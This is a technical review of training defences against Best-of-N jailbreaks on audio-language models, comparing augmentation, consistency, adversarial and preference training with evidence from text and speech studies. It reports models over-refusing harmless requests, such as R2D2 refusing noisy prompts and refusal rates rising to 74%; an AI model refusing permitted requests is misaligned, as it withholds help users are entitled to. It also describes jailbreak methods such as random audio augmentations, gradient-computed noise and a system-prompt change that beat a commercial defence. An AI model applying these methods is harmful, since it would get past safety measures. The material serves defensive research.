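The harmless questions used in training need careful selection because they affect how often the model refuses harmless requests. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo make 700 harmful questions harmless by changing one to three words in each. They converted all the questions to speech with Google's text-to-speech software, using randomly chosen American voices. After training with the reworded questions, Qwen2-Audio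 refused 10.1% of harmless test questions, compared with 16.6% after training with unrelated harmless questions. The difference averaged 6.2 percentage points across three Qwen models. However, the reworded questions made Qwen2-Audio slightly less safe, as it gave harmful answers to 1.3% of spoken requests instead of 0.9%.

Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) worked on a larger scale in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*. They made 6,600 recordings of harmful requests, about four hours of speech, with 2 to 26 synthetic speakers for each request. They mixed these with up to 150 hours of harmless questions.

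The refusals used in training can come from people, another model or the model itself. Their wording also affects how the trained model responds to harmless questions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared refusals that only decline, only give a reason, or do both, and reports that models trained on reasons alone answered more of the harmless questions that merely sound dangerous.

In step 5, developers usually freeze the audio encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only the later parts of the model. A given recording then produces the same encoder output before and after training. Because the encoder cannot learn to ignore background music, the language model has to learn to refuse the request for all the different vectors that the alterations produce.

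### The loss, and why harmless recordings need altering too

Write $H$ for the harmful recordings, $B$ for the harmless ones and $G$ for the distribution of augmentations. If $g(x)$ is recording $x$ after augmentation $g$, the loss is

$$L(w) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim H,\,g\sim G}\bigl[-\log P_w(r\mid g(x))\bigr] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B,\,g\sim G}\bigl[-\log P_w(y\mid g(x))\bigr]$$

where $r$ is a refusal, $y$ is a normal answer and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random draws. It is the standard refusal-training objective with an extra average over augmentations. This is training by imitation, because it rewards the model for reproducing given answers.

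If a developer alters only the harmful recordings, background music appears in training only alongside refusals, and the model can lower its loss by refusing whenever there is music. It would then refuse someone who asks for a recipe with the radio on. The developer can remove this link between music and refusal by giving each harmless recording the same six random numbers and the same background clips as its harmful counterpart, so that only the words differ. The benign refusal rate also has to include altered harmless recordings, because a model with this problem would still answer clean harmless requests normally and almost never answer altered harmful ones.

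The voice can also reveal whether a question is harmful. Alexos and colleagues used two publicly available speech programs to voice the harmful questions and an in-house program to voice the harmless ones. A model could learn to refuse anything spoken in the first two programs' voices. They tested on 66 harmful questions from the same synthetic set, so the test could not show whether this had happened.

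The weight $\alpha$ affects both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless questions. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained the text model Qwen3-8B on refusals of harmful political requests. Unsafe answers on a range of other tests fell from 26.3% to 0.14%, but refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 2% to 74%.

Training on harmless recordings alone weakens a model's refusals. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three audio-language models on ordinary spoken questions. In the worst case, harmful answers from Kimi-Audio, an open model, rose from 4.6% to 87.1%. That run used the quarter of the harmless data closest in meaning to harmful requests. Yang and colleagues also trained on close harmless counterparts of harmful requests, but they included refusals of the harmful versions and the loss of safety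 was very small, so using such counterparts seems to be a good idea only when they are paired with those refusals.

### Consistency between clean and altered recordings

Instead of supplying a refusal, a developer can train the model to respond to an altered recording as it responds to the clean one. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, give the general form, which in this notation is

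$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,g_1,\,g_2}\bigl[d\bigl(f_w(g_1(x)),\,f_w(g_2(x))\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $f_w$ is what should stay the same, either the answer or the model's internal activations, and $d$ measures how much it differs between the two versions. One version is usually clean.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of training on written requests. To train on answers, they saved the model's response to each plain harmful request and trained the model to give that response to a disguised version, for instance one wrapped in role-play. To train on activations, they penalised the squared distance between the model's internal activations on the plain and disguised requests. Training on answers cut the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set. Averaged over two sets,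 it left 5.7% of attacks successful, compared with 38.1% for training on activations. However, the model then answered only 75.5% of harmless questions that look harmful, against 88.3%. The researchers had left out the usual harmless training examples to keep the comparison clean, and expected adding them to help.

Later results for activation consistency training are more favourable. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) found it competitive with other training-based defences on five reasoning models.

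Activations are awkward to compare in audio. Irpan and colleagues compared them only over the text that both prompts share at the end, because training at every position made the model unstable. An augmentation changes the whole recording, and a change of speed also moves every word to a different position, so only the few tokens after the audio can be matched between the two prompts.

Yang and colleagues' main method avoids this by using a single vector, the model's last internal state before it writes its first word. They estimated the average change $\Delta$ that turns an answer into a refusal, then trained the model to add it for harmful questions and subtract it for harmless ones. Adapted to altered recordings (which they did not use), the loss would be

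$$\sum_{x\in H}\bigl\|v_w(g(x)) - (v_{0}(x)+\Delta)\bigr\|^2 + \sum_{x\in B}\bigl\|v_w(g(x)) - (v_{0}(x)-\Delta)\bigr\|^2 + \|w-w_0\|^2$$

where $v_w$ is that last state, $v_0$ is the same state in the original model and the final term discourages large changes to the weights. On plain speech, this gave Qwen2-Audio a benign refusal rate of 2.1%, much better than the 10.1% from imitating the first word of a refusal. Harmful answers to spoken requests were slightly more common, at 2.4%.

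#### Learning from the model's own answers

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that imitating saved answers makes a model memorise the surface of its training examples. They let the model being trained answer the disguised request, then have a frozen copy of the original model score each token of that answer as if it were replying to the plain request. With recordings in place of text, the loss is

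$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_w(\cdot\mid g(x))}\sum_k\Bigl[\log P_w(y_k\mid y_{<k},g(x)) - \log P_{w_0}(y_k\mid y_{<k},x)\Bigr]$$

where $y_k$ is the answer's $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ is everything before it. If the model starts to comply with an altered recording, the frozen copy gives those words a very low probability and the loss is large.

With only 100 harmful requests for training, this method blocked about 99% of attacks on new requests, even from an attacking model trained against each defended model in turn. Imitating saved answers blocked 87%. (The introduction gives 87% as the share of requests the attacker broke, which contradicts the abstract and would make the gap far wider.)

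These defences all used written requests. The nearest audio equivalent is *CORD* (2026), which trains an audio-language model on its own answers so that it reasons about speech as well as it does about text. Refusal training could take the same approach, using the written request as the clean version of the spoken one. That would suit a model whose refusals come mostly from text training.

#### What consistency can and cannot fix

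A consistent model responds to altered requests as it does to clean ones. Irpan and colleagues warn that such a model can become consistently unsafe, and they kept only requests that the model refused in plain form. The smaller Voxtral model refused just 60% of clean harmful speech in Foo and Lee's tests, so that rule would discard about 40% of the requests. Refusals for those requests would have to come from another source.

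The method of Han and colleagues is also limited in how far it can lower the risk, because its loss is smallest when an altered recording is exactly as likely to get a harmful answer as the clean one. Against such a model, Best-of-N jailbreaking would do no better than sending the original recording repeatedly. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, repeating the original succeeded on far fewer requests than Best-of-N, and its line on the logarithmic plot was less steep. Perfect consistency should therefore flatten the success curve as well as lower it, although some of the difference in slope may come from the lower success rates. Imitation has no such limit, because its target is always a refusal.

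### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training replaces the average over augmentations with a maximum:

$$\min_w\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim H}\Bigl[\max_{g\in S}\,-\log P_w(r\mid g(x))\Bigr] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B,\,g\sim G}\bigl[-\log P_w(y\mid g(x))\bigr]$$

$S$ is the set of changes the training allows. It needs firm limits, or the worst case will be a recording that nobody can understand.

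Alexos and colleagues search for the maximum with the model's gradients. Starting from a harmful recording $x_0$, they repeat

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x_i,\,y_{\text{agree}})\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the loss for an agreeing answer and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step nudges every reading in the waveform in the direction that makes agreement more likely. After 30 or 50 steps, they train the model to refuse the result. They alternate passes over these recordings with passes over unaltered harmless speech. (Their printed formula mentions only the agreeing answer, but their step-by-step algorithm trains on the refusal.)

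This produces recordings very different from those in Best-of-N jailbreaking. The computed noise has a signal-to-noise ratio above 50 decibels, so its power is less than a hundred-thousandth of the voice's. A typical background sound in Best-of-N has a tenth of the voice's power. Computing the noise finds the worst alteration very close to the clean recording, while Best-of-N samples at random from a much larger range of alterations, so a model could be robust to either method without being robust to the other.

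Huang and colleagues instead add a disturbance of size $\rho$ to the model's internal activations, in the direction that most increases the refusal loss, and train the model to refuse anyway. The results depend on $\rho$. With $\rho=10$, the rate of harmful answers to recordings with computed noise fell to 1.25%. With $\rho=100$, it was 28.75%, slightly higher than with no disturbance, and accuracy on biology questions fell from 46.1% to 38.7%. The researchers suspect that the larger disturbance made the task too hard to learn.

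Gradients may not help much in finding the Best-of-N augmentations that a model fails to refuse. Hughes and colleagues concluded that step-by-step searches might struggle, because small changes usually make a successful recording fail. A defender could instead draw $k$ random augmentations of each request, compute the model's probability of refusing each one, and train only on the one it is least likely to refuse. With $k=1$ this is ordinary random training, and as $k$ grows it approaches training on the worst possible augmentation. The attacker also samples at random, but the defender can read the probabilities directly instead of waiting for a harmful answer to appear.

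### Why rare failures are hard to train away

Training on 1,000 harmful requests for three passes, with 10 new augmentations of each request per pass, uses 30,000 altered recordings. If every request has a 0.0001 probability of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, sending each recording once would produce only about three harmful answers, with a 5% chance of producing none. Reusing the same 10 augmentations on every pass leaves 10,000 different recordings, which would produce about one harmful answer. Yet an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts at each request would get a harmful answer for 63% of the requests.

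Training also uses recordings that the model would have refused, because the loss depends on the probability of a refusal, but this has a limited effect. If the model can give only one refusal or one harmful answer, and $z$ is the logarithm of the odds of refusing, the imitation loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. The size of its slope with respect to $z$ measures how strongly a recording pushes the model towards refusal, and it equals the probability of a harmful answer. Added together, the slopes for all 30,000 recordings come to 3. A single request that the model answers half the time would contribute 15 over its own 30 recordings. Training will therefore mostly affect the requests for which refusal is easiest to break.

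The training signal also depends on how failures are distributed across augmentations. If every augmentation has the same 0.0001 chance of getting a harmful answer, all recordings are equally informative. If one augmentation in 1,000 gets a harmful answer 10% of the time and the rest never do, about 30 of the 30,000 recordings use one of these augmentations, and they provide nearly all the training signal. Choosing the worst of 100 random augmentations for each recording would raise that number to about 2,900. This requires three million probability calculations, which take much less compute than generating and grading three million answers.

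Preference training pushes differently. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a preferred answer and a rejected one, here a refusal and a harmful answer, and minimises

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-\beta(z-z_0)}\bigr),\qquad z=\log P_w(r\mid g(x))-\log P_w(y_{\text{harm}}\mid g(x))$$

where $z_0$ is the value of $z$ before training and $\beta$ is a constant, often about 0.1. Because the loss measures improvement from the starting point, its initial push does not depend on how safe the recording already is:

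| Chance of a harmful answer | Push from imitation | Initial push from DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

In this simplified picture, DPO raises the log-odds of refusing by similar amounts for every recording. Adding 2.3 to the log-odds cuts any small chance of failure to a tenth, so DPO should shift the success curve. Imitation alone could do worse than a shift, because it mostly lowers the high values of $p$. Either method might do better in practice if what the model learns from easy requests carries over to hard ones.

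A real model can comply in many ways, but DPO makes only the harmful answers in its training pairs less likely. In Irpan and colleagues' tests, DPO often stopped at least as many jailbreaks as consistency training, but it caused more refusals of harmless requests. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), however, found that adding DPO after imitation in Hausa reduced false refusals to 11% while the model still refused every harmful prompt. But 94–95% of those refusals were in poor Hausa, since DPO rewards only the difference between two answers and not the quality of either.

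### Training on the successes an attack finds

Hughes and colleagues suggested training on the jailbreaks that Best-of-N finds, which would concentrate on recordings the model has failed to refuse. Irpan and colleagues did something similar with text. They kept only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered when disguised, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model.

With audio, a successful recording may have succeeded mostly by luck. When replayed, the median successful recording got a harmful answer only about 2% of the time. Training the model to refuse such a recording does no harm, but its imitation loss is just 0.02, compared with 0.51 for one that succeeds 40% of the time. The half of successful recordings at or below the median will therefore add little to the loss.

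To filter out recordings that succeeded by luck, a defender can replay each successful recording 20 times and keep those that succeed at least twice more. This keeps almost every recording with a 40% chance of success and only 6% of those with a 2% chance. A defender with access to the model's weights can more quickly calculate the probability that the response will begin by complying, though this only roughly indicates the chance of success.

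Altered requests that draw a harmful answer only by chance are more useful for preference training. Each comes with a harmful answer from the model itself, which can serve as the rejected response in a preference pair. The training signal against that answer does not weaken just because the answer was unlikely.

Even with perfect filtering, the attack provides no training examples for the requests it fails to break. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, that was 41% of requests after 7,200 attempts, and these requests determine the attack's success rate at high numbers of attempts. Training on successful attacks therefore risks improving refusals only for the requests that were easiest to break.

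The other problem is the number of attempts needed. A model's weaknesses change as it learns, so the defender has to attack each new version to collect new successes. At a success rate of 1.2%, finding 100 successes takes about 8,300 attempts. If each round of training cuts the rate tenfold, the next two rounds take about 83,000 and 830,000 attempts. Grader errors also matter more as the rate falls. If the grader wrongly counts one refusal in 10,000 as a success, then once the true success rate is down to one in 10,000, about half of the recorded successes are refusals.

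Altered recordings that have already got a model to answer are probably best used to supplement randomly altered ones. Training on them alone would risk the memorising that Han and colleagues describe, and a model that has memorised a recording may still answer another that sounds the same.

### Settings that matter

#### Spread and combination of effects

The defender can start by altering the training audio with the attack's published spread, σ = 0.25, but an attacker can change that value. Training only on a wider spread produces too few recordings like those in the published attack. In that attack, 76% of recordings have all six random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, but with σ = 0.5 only 10% do. Mixing several spreads covers both the published attack and wider versions of it. At the widest spreads, the defender should run a speech recogniser over the altered recordings and discard those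 it cannot transcribe. Otherwise the model learns to refuse noise, or to answer harmless questions that nobody could have heard.

Most training recordings should combine several effects. The attack always uses all six, and models already withstand single effects well, so recordings with only one would add little to the loss. It is still worth leaving out some effects at random, changing their order, and drawing background clips from a large collection, because an attacker can easily vary all of these.

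#### Synthetic or human voices

Nearly all of these studies used synthetic speech, which is cheap but may not reveal the same weaknesses as human speech. Hughes and colleagues applied the same 480 augmentations to human recordings and five synthetic voices. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the correlation in how hard each request was to break was weakest between human voices and two expressive synthetic voices, one laughing and one nervous. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, this correlation was above 0.5 for every pair of voices.

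Hughes and colleagues said they were releasing their recordings of people reading harmful requests, though Alexos and colleagues later wrote, in 2025, that they knew of no public collection of this kind. The Hughes recordings are the natural test set for this attack, and training on them would spoil the test. A developer would do better to pay for new human recordings of other requests, even a few hundred, and use synthetic voices for the rest of the training data.

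#### Number of distinct requests

A developer could make 30,000 recordings from 1,000 requests with 30 augmentations each or from 10,000 requests with three each. Using fewer requests is cheaper, because new requests have to be written, checked and voiced, while new augmentations cost almost nothing. Han and colleagues found that training on 100 requests can be enough to protect new requests against disguises in text, but they did not test altered sound. If each spoken request has its own scattered weak points, a model gains little from a thirtieth version of the same request, and more varied requests are probably worth the expense.

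## Evidence from text models

The closest evidence comes from text models, which researchers have tested with the same random changes before and after extra safety training. But the exact experiment, training a model on randomly altered requests and then testing it on such requests, is missing for text too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) trained models on requests with random suffixes but, as *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* points out, tested them only against suffixes found by an optimising search.

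### Twenty-five random changes per request

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* covers 17 open models, three of which are versions of others with an added defence. The researchers took 450 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and made 25 randomly altered versions of each. Some alterations inserted a string of random characters at the start, the end or somewhere in between. Others replaced, added or deleted single characters throughout the request. In both cases, the number of characters involved was 5% of the request's length. In the main experiments the models used greedy decoding, so only the changes to the request could change the answer.

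Single-character changes got past the model's refusals more often than inserted strings did. Llama 3 8B complied with 23.6% of the plain requests. With 25 versions of each request, the rate averaged 25.3% for inserted strings and 35.6% for single-character changes. The researchers suspect that changes within words alter how the model splits the request into tokens, whereas a string added at one end leaves the request intact. Audio augmentations are more like the single-character changes, since changes to speed, pitch and background noise affect the whole recording.

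These percentages only approximate how often repeated attempts succeed at least once. An automatic judge graded the answers, and when the researchers checked 1,220 sets of answers by hand, they found that counting any single hit gave too many false alarms. They therefore required at least three hits out of 25 for replaced characters and two for added or deleted ones, but only one for suffixes and plain requests. This removes many of the judge's mistakes but also hides rare successes. For example, a request with a 4% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts, but only an 8% chance of at least three.

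### A model that learned to refuse noise

R2D2 is a version of Zephyr 7B, an open model with little safety training of its own. The team that created HarmBench trained it adversarially against GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to search for a suffix that makes it comply. The training suffixes were always 20 tokens long. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* tested whether the protection carried over to random suffixes of different lengths, this time counting any single hit as a success:

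| Suffix length in characters | Harmful requests answered at least once in 25 attempts | Harmful requests answered, per attempt | Harmless requests answered, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.5% | 33.0% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 56.0% | 16.3% | 68.7% |
| 15 | 41.8% | 9.2% | 56.4% |
| 25 | 25.5% | 4.6% | 44.7% |
| 35 | 21.8% | 3.5% | 42.2% |
| 50 | 19.8% | 3.2% | 41.2% |

The original Zephyr answered 94% to 96% of the harmful requests at least once, whatever the suffix length. R2D2's protection held for suffixes of 25 characters (about 22 tokens, close to the training length) or more, but faded for shorter ones. The researchers note that the reverse usually happens with image classifiers, where adversarial training protects against changes up to the strength used in training and fails beyond it.

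The last column shows a possible reason. As the suffix grew, R2D2 also refused more harmless requests, often with the stock refusal from its adversarial training. With a 25-character suffix, it answered 44.7% of them, compared with 84.9% for the original model. The researchers suspect shortcut learning, in which a model learns to rely on an easy cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training. Here the cue would be gibberish at the end of the request.

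The results for plain requests make this more convincing. Without any suffix, R2D2 answered 62% of the harmful requests on the first attempt, so an attacker would do much better to send a plain request once than to send 25 versions with long random suffixes. R2D2 was also weak against random deletions, which leave no gibberish behind, and still answered 86.4% of requests under the stricter two-hit rule. The shortcut doesn't fully explain R2D2's refusals, though, because with a 25-character suffix the model was still about ten times as likely to answer a harmless request as a harmful one.

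In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used a second language model as a filter to read each written request and block it if it seemed dangerous or looked like an attempted jailbreak. With Llama 3 8B, the filter missed two of 159 plain harmful requests but only one of 1,590 randomly altered ones. They suggest that the alterations make a request look suspicious. The filter blocked only one of 250 harmless requests, but none of these had random alterations, so the test did not measure whether it also blocks harmless requests with odd spelling.

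The shortcut would probably do more damage in an audio-language model, because background noise is far more common in harmless speech than random characters are in harmless text. A model that had learned to refuse noisy requests could also look very safe against the standard attack and then fail when the attacker reduced the noise. A fair test would therefore include milder augmentations and the unaltered recording.

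### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal activations on harmful text rather than teaching it to write a refusal. Developers run harmful requests and answers through the original model and record its activations. They then train a copy so that its activations on the same text point in an unrelated direction, while its activations on harmless text stay as they were. If the copy starts to write something harmful, its answer should break down into useless text. Because the method targets the harmful content itself, it may depend less on how the request is disguised.

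In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, circuit breaking helped much more than R2D2's training. Averaged over the six kinds of random change, circuit breaking cut the success rate from 84.3% to 28.4% on Mistral 7B and from 30.5% to 14.3% on Llama 3 8B. R2D2's training cut it from 95.0% to 76.0%. Mistral's gain was larger than Llama's partly because Mistral started with no explicit safety training. The study did not report how often the circuit-broken models refused harmless requests with random changes, so it can't rule out that they learned to refuse altered requests whether or not they were harmful.

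### Does altering the request beat asking again?

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* also compared 25 altered requests with 25 repeats of the plain request at temperature 1. Altering the request often worked less well than repeating it, and single-character changes worked better on only two of eight models. This seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues, who found that alterations helped on every model they tested. In their text experiments, 500 altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 repeats, depending on the model.

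The conflict comes partly from the counting rule, which required two or three hits for altered requests but only one for plain ones. When one hit is enough for both, single-character changes beat plain repetition on five of the eight models. On Llama 3 8B, their average success rate rises from 44.6% to 54.9%, compared with 44.9% for plain repetition. The true difference probably lies between the results under the two rules, because the judge made more mistakes on altered requests.

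*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* also used much milder alterations than Hughes and colleagues, who applied three changes at once, shuffling the middle letters of most longer words, capitalising letters at random and replacing about 6% of characters. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* used one kind of change at a time on 5% of characters, and found that stronger single-character changes tended to work better.

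Finally, several of the models in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* were so easy to break that altering requests could not raise the success rate much. Repeating the request unaltered succeeded for 98% of requests on Zephyr and 92% on Mistral. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These caveats don't affect the finding that random suffixes did worse than plain repetition on all eight models, since the one-hit rule applied to both. The difference was 17 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. So even models without R2D2's training may be slightly more likely to refuse when a prompt contains gibberish. The audio attack behaves more like the heavier text attack, because altered recordings clearly worked better than repeated ones.

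### Thousands of attempts against trained defences

Hughes and colleagues ran the text attack on a circuit-broken Llama 3 8B with up to 10,000 attempts per request. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for the ordinary model. They call the ordinary model Llama 3.1 8B in one place and Llama 3 8B in another. If it was Llama 3.1, some of the gap may not come from circuit breaking.

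Even so, the gain from circuit breaking looks substantial. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that random character changes broke 89% of requests on an undefended Llama 3.1 8B within 100 attempts, so it must have passed 52% well before that. If circuit breaking only shifted the curve of success rate against attempts, an attacker would need over 100 times as many attempts to reach the same success rate. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different test sets and graders.

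Cygnet, a commercial service from Gray Swan, protects a Llama 3 model with circuit breaking and other, undisclosed defences. The standard attack succeeded on only 5% of requests after 6,000 attempts. When Hughes and colleagues changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, the success rate rose to 67%. (A figure caption gives 86%, without explaining the difference.) In 90% of the answers their classifier flagged, the circuit breaker activated, but only after the model had given some harmful information.

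The apparent ceiling near 5% in the first Cygnet result depended on the system prompt as well as on the random changes. Similarly, an apparent ceiling for an audio-language model might not hold if an attacker added a spoken prefix, so a low, flat curve is good evidence only about the version of the attack that produced it.

The researchers also reported online that the attack reached a 69.2% success rate on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, and that a quick manual check found very few false positives. GPT-4o Mini passed 69.2% somewhere between 100 and 250 attempts, so o1-mini needed roughly 12 to 30 times as many. The researchers took this as a sign that training o1-mini to reason had helped a bit. But the two models differ in many other ways, and a single result doesn't show how quickly the attack's success rate on o1-mini rises with more attempts.

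Since then, several groups have tested defences against repeated attempts, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted the exponent for one model before and after training against random changes. Armstrong and colleagues made the most explicit prediction. Their filter blocked about 99.7% of altered requests in every set they tried, so they expected the exponent to stay the same and jailbreaking to become about 500 times harder. They tested the filter on lists of requests and never ran the full attack against a filtered model. The filter missed two of 1,000 successful jailbreaks, which gives a confidence interval from about 140 to several thousand times harder.

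A defence that is equally effective across sets of requests may also not be equally effective for each request. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives an example with Gemma 2 9B. A self-check, in which the model checks each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while a separate classifier stopped only 95.6%. After 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, the self-check had failed on 12 requests and the classifier on 10. If the classifier's failures had been spread evenly, nearly every request would have broken. They must have been concentrated on a few requests, which is the pattern that produces a ceiling on the number of requests broken. The self-check failed only about 20 times, spread over 12 requests, so further attempts would probably have broken more requests.

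### Shift, lower exponent or ceiling?

When asked online, Hughes and colleagues said that circuit breaking changed the exponent "a bit" compared with ordinary Llama 3, which was some evidence of more than a shift.

The correlations between models also suggest this. The rank correlations in request difficulty were usually 0.6 to 0.8, but fell to between 0.3 and 0.5 for the circuit-broken model. Multiplying every $p$ by the same factor would have left the order unchanged, so circuit breaking must have helped with some requests much more than others. This still doesn't establish a lower exponent, because the exponent could stay the same if the extra protection was unrelated to how hard a request was before.

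The slope comparison is weaker than it appears because the ordinary Llama curve is a poor baseline, levelling off after human review and falling steeply without it. More generally, the slope in Biroli's model steepens as attempts increase, so a defence that only shifts the curve would also give a flatter slope at the same number of attempts.

Biroli's fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply a success rate of 93% and a local exponent of about 1.0 after 1,000 attempts. If a defence made every $p$ a hundred times smaller, the success rate would fall to 23% and the exponent to about 0.4. Someone who compared the two exponents at 1,000 attempts would wrongly conclude that the defence had flattened the curve, when it had only shifted it. Comparing them at the same success rate avoids this mistake.

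#### What 25 attempts can and cannot show

R2D2's results rule out the simplest kind of shift, in which training lowers every request's $p$ by the same factor. With 25-character suffixes, training cut the average chance of success per attempt from 83.0% to 4.6%, a factor of about 18. If every request's $p$ had fallen by that factor, at least 63% of the requests would have broken within 25 attempts, but only 25.5% did. Training must have made most requests very hard to break with these suffixes while leaving a minority fairly easy.

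The success rates at 1 and 25 attempts give a slope for each model, but how the slopes compare depends on the choice of vertical axis, because the two models are on such different parts of their curves. On the usual plot of −log(attack success rate), the exponent is 0.35 for Zephyr and 0.25 for R2D2, so extra attempts seem to help the attacker less against R2D2. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* instead uses the logarithm of the odds of success. On that axis, the slope from the same data is 0.37 for Zephyr and 0.61 for R2D2, which suggests that extra attempts help the attacker more against R2D2.

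The bigger problem is that 25 attempts reveal almost nothing about the requests that didn't break. Suppose a quarter of requests break easily and the other three quarters all share one small chance per attempt:

| Chance per attempt for the harder requests | Success after 25 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 27% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.00001 | 25% | 26% | 32% |
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

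With 450 requests, the sampling error at 25 attempts is about two percentage points, so the three cases would be nearly impossible to tell apart. By 10,000 attempts, one model would have failed completely and another would have reached a ceiling.

A statistical model can extrapolate somewhat beyond a short run of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues used 10 attempts per request to predict success at 50, with errors of between 0.25 and 1.83 percentage points in two tests. In simulations with 159 requests, their estimates from 50 attempts were nearly as good as those from 1,000. But the average chance of success in those simulations was about 9%, far higher than a defender would hope for. Feng, Liu and colleagues also assumed a beta distribution, under which every request eventually succeeds given enough attempts, so fitting their model to a short run cannot show whether success would level off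 below 100%.

#### A sign that training can flatten the curve

The best evidence for flattening may come from ordinary safety training. Biroli compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after its instruction and safety training, using many more samples than the R2D2 test. The average barrier, $-\log p$, rose from 0.72 to 4.40, and its standard deviation across requests rose from 0.32 to 1.76. A pure shift would have added the same amount to every request's barrier and left the standard deviation unchanged.

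Both figures grew roughly sixfold. Raising every $p$ to the sixth power would have about the same effect, and would flatten the curve. Before training, a request two standard deviations harder than average took about twice as many attempts as an average one, and afterwards it took more than 30 times as many.

This comparison starts from a model that almost never refuses, so its result may not hold when a developer adds augmented recordings to the training of a model that already refuses well. The automatic judge also flagged many harmless answers. Safety training doesn't always produce such a wide spread. The standard deviation was only 0.55 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 0.69 for Gemma 2 9B, although Biroli used a different strength of noise for each model.

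The training method may matter. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had similar average barriers, but Llama's came mostly from the part that varies with each alteration and Gemma's from the part that belongs to the request. Biroli notes that Meta trained Llama on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while Google trained Gemma by reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. This possible link is worth investigating, but a comparison of only two models that differ in many other respects can't establish it.

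## Evidence from speech models

Two studies have each done part of the missing experiment, which is to train a speech model to refuse randomly altered harmful requests. Alexos and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful recordings altered with computed noise rather than random changes. Feng and colleagues attacked ten models with random changes, but tested only defences that do not change the model's weights.

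### Training against computed noise

Alexos and colleagues built their own models by joining a speech encoder to each of two versions of FLAN-T5, a family of text models from Google, with 800 million and 3 billion parameters. They taught each model to transcribe 960 hours of read speech and then to give written answers to 150 hours of harmless spoken questions. These base models had little resistance to harmful requests. The larger one gave unsafe answers to about four in ten of them, even when the audio was unaltered.

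From each base model they made two safer versions. One went through ordinary refusal training on about four hours of plain harmful speech. The other went through adversarial training on the same recordings with computed noise added. To test the models, they computed new noise for 66 harmful requests that they had kept out of the training set. The search for this noise took 50 steps, and the step size controlled how far each step moved the waveform. The larger model gave these shares of safe answers:

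| Step size | Base model | Ordinary refusal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain speech) | 59.1% | 97.0% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 40.9% | 78.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.0005 | 16.7% | 60.6% | 77.3% |
| 0.001 (as in training) | 12.1% | 48.5% | 71.2% |

Against the strongest noise, unsafe answers fell from 51.5% with ordinary refusal training to 28.8% with adversarial training. The smaller model remained easy to break, giving unsafe answers to 92% of requests after ordinary refusal training and to 67% after the best adversarial run.

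The benefit of adversarial training depended heavily on how much harmless speech it included. With 150 hours, the larger model gave safe answers 71.2% of the time under the strongest attack. With 25 hours, it did so only 18.2% of the time, far worse than with ordinary refusal training. The smaller model did best with 50 hours. Another developer using the same method could easily choose the wrong amount and make a model less safe.

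A language model judged the answers and caught only 65% of those that people labelled unsafe, so the true rates of unsafe answers are probably higher than reported. The perfect score on plain speech comes from only 66 requests, and a model that failed on 3% of such requests would still get a perfect score about 13% of the time.

The study measured usefulness as the share of answers relevant to the question. This share was 83% after ordinary refusal training and 86% after adversarial training. Both figures come from the attacked harmful requests, so they do not measure how often either model refuses harmless ones.

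These results are somewhat encouraging for augmentation-based safety training. The test requests were new to the model, so it had learned something more general than how to refuse particular recordings. But they are not direct evidence about random augmentations, because the computed noise is far too faint to speed up a recording or lower a voice by two semitones.

Some protection might still carry over. Hughes and colleagues found that inaudible differences in the waveform cut a successful recording's later success rate by a third, so some Best-of-N successes also depend on tiny details. Adversarial training could make a model less sensitive to them, but that alone would only spread the chance of success more evenly among similar recordings. A request's average $p$ would fall only if the model also became more likely to refuse those recordings.

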